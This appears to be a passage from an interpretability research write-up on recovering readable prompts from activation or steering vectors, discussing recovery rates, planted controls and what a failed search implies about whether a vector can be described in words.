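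Recovery also depends on how much information the target contains. For strings of up to three tokens in TinyStories-33M, SODA recovered 94.1% when it had the full probabilities for 100 output tokens, but only 16.7% when it had just the text. With less information, more strings fit the target, so a method can match the target without finding the original string.

Planted vectors are probably easier to invert than most, because they come from instructions. Their recovery rate is therefore likely an upper limit on the rate for vectors made in other ways, such as by gradient descent.

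### Whether a failed search shows that words are not enough

The recovery rate determines how much a failed search should change our minds. Suppose we start with a 50% probability that a vector has a short readable inverse. A failed search lowers that to 47% if the method recovers 10% of planted instructions, and to 9% if it recovers 90%. Without a planted control, we don't know the recovery rate.

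The strongest evidence that a vector cannot be put into words would be a high recovery rate combined with failures by methods that have different weaknesses, such as gradient search, sampling under a prior and a trained generator. We can expect some such vectors to exist because there are too few short prompts to come close to every point in activation space. Fluent text would need more than 470 tokens to carry even one bit for each of 2,048 entries. Training can also produce vectors that nobody derived from a sentence. Turner and colleagues' eloquent mathematician may be an example of a behaviour that no prompt produces.

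However, most of those bits may have no effect on behaviour. A vector made from requests for German has as many entries as any other, but its effect can be described in three words. The evil-twin experiments are also a strong counterexample to the simple form of the inference. Each of the 100 original prompts was itself a readable text that worked, but a search that started from sensible English guesses still usually ended in gibberish.

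Failing to find a readable prompt that causes the behaviour also doesn't show that no description exists, because a description can be true without causing the behaviour. Zhang, Yang and colleagues' soft prompts, for example, were easier to describe than to replace with instructions.
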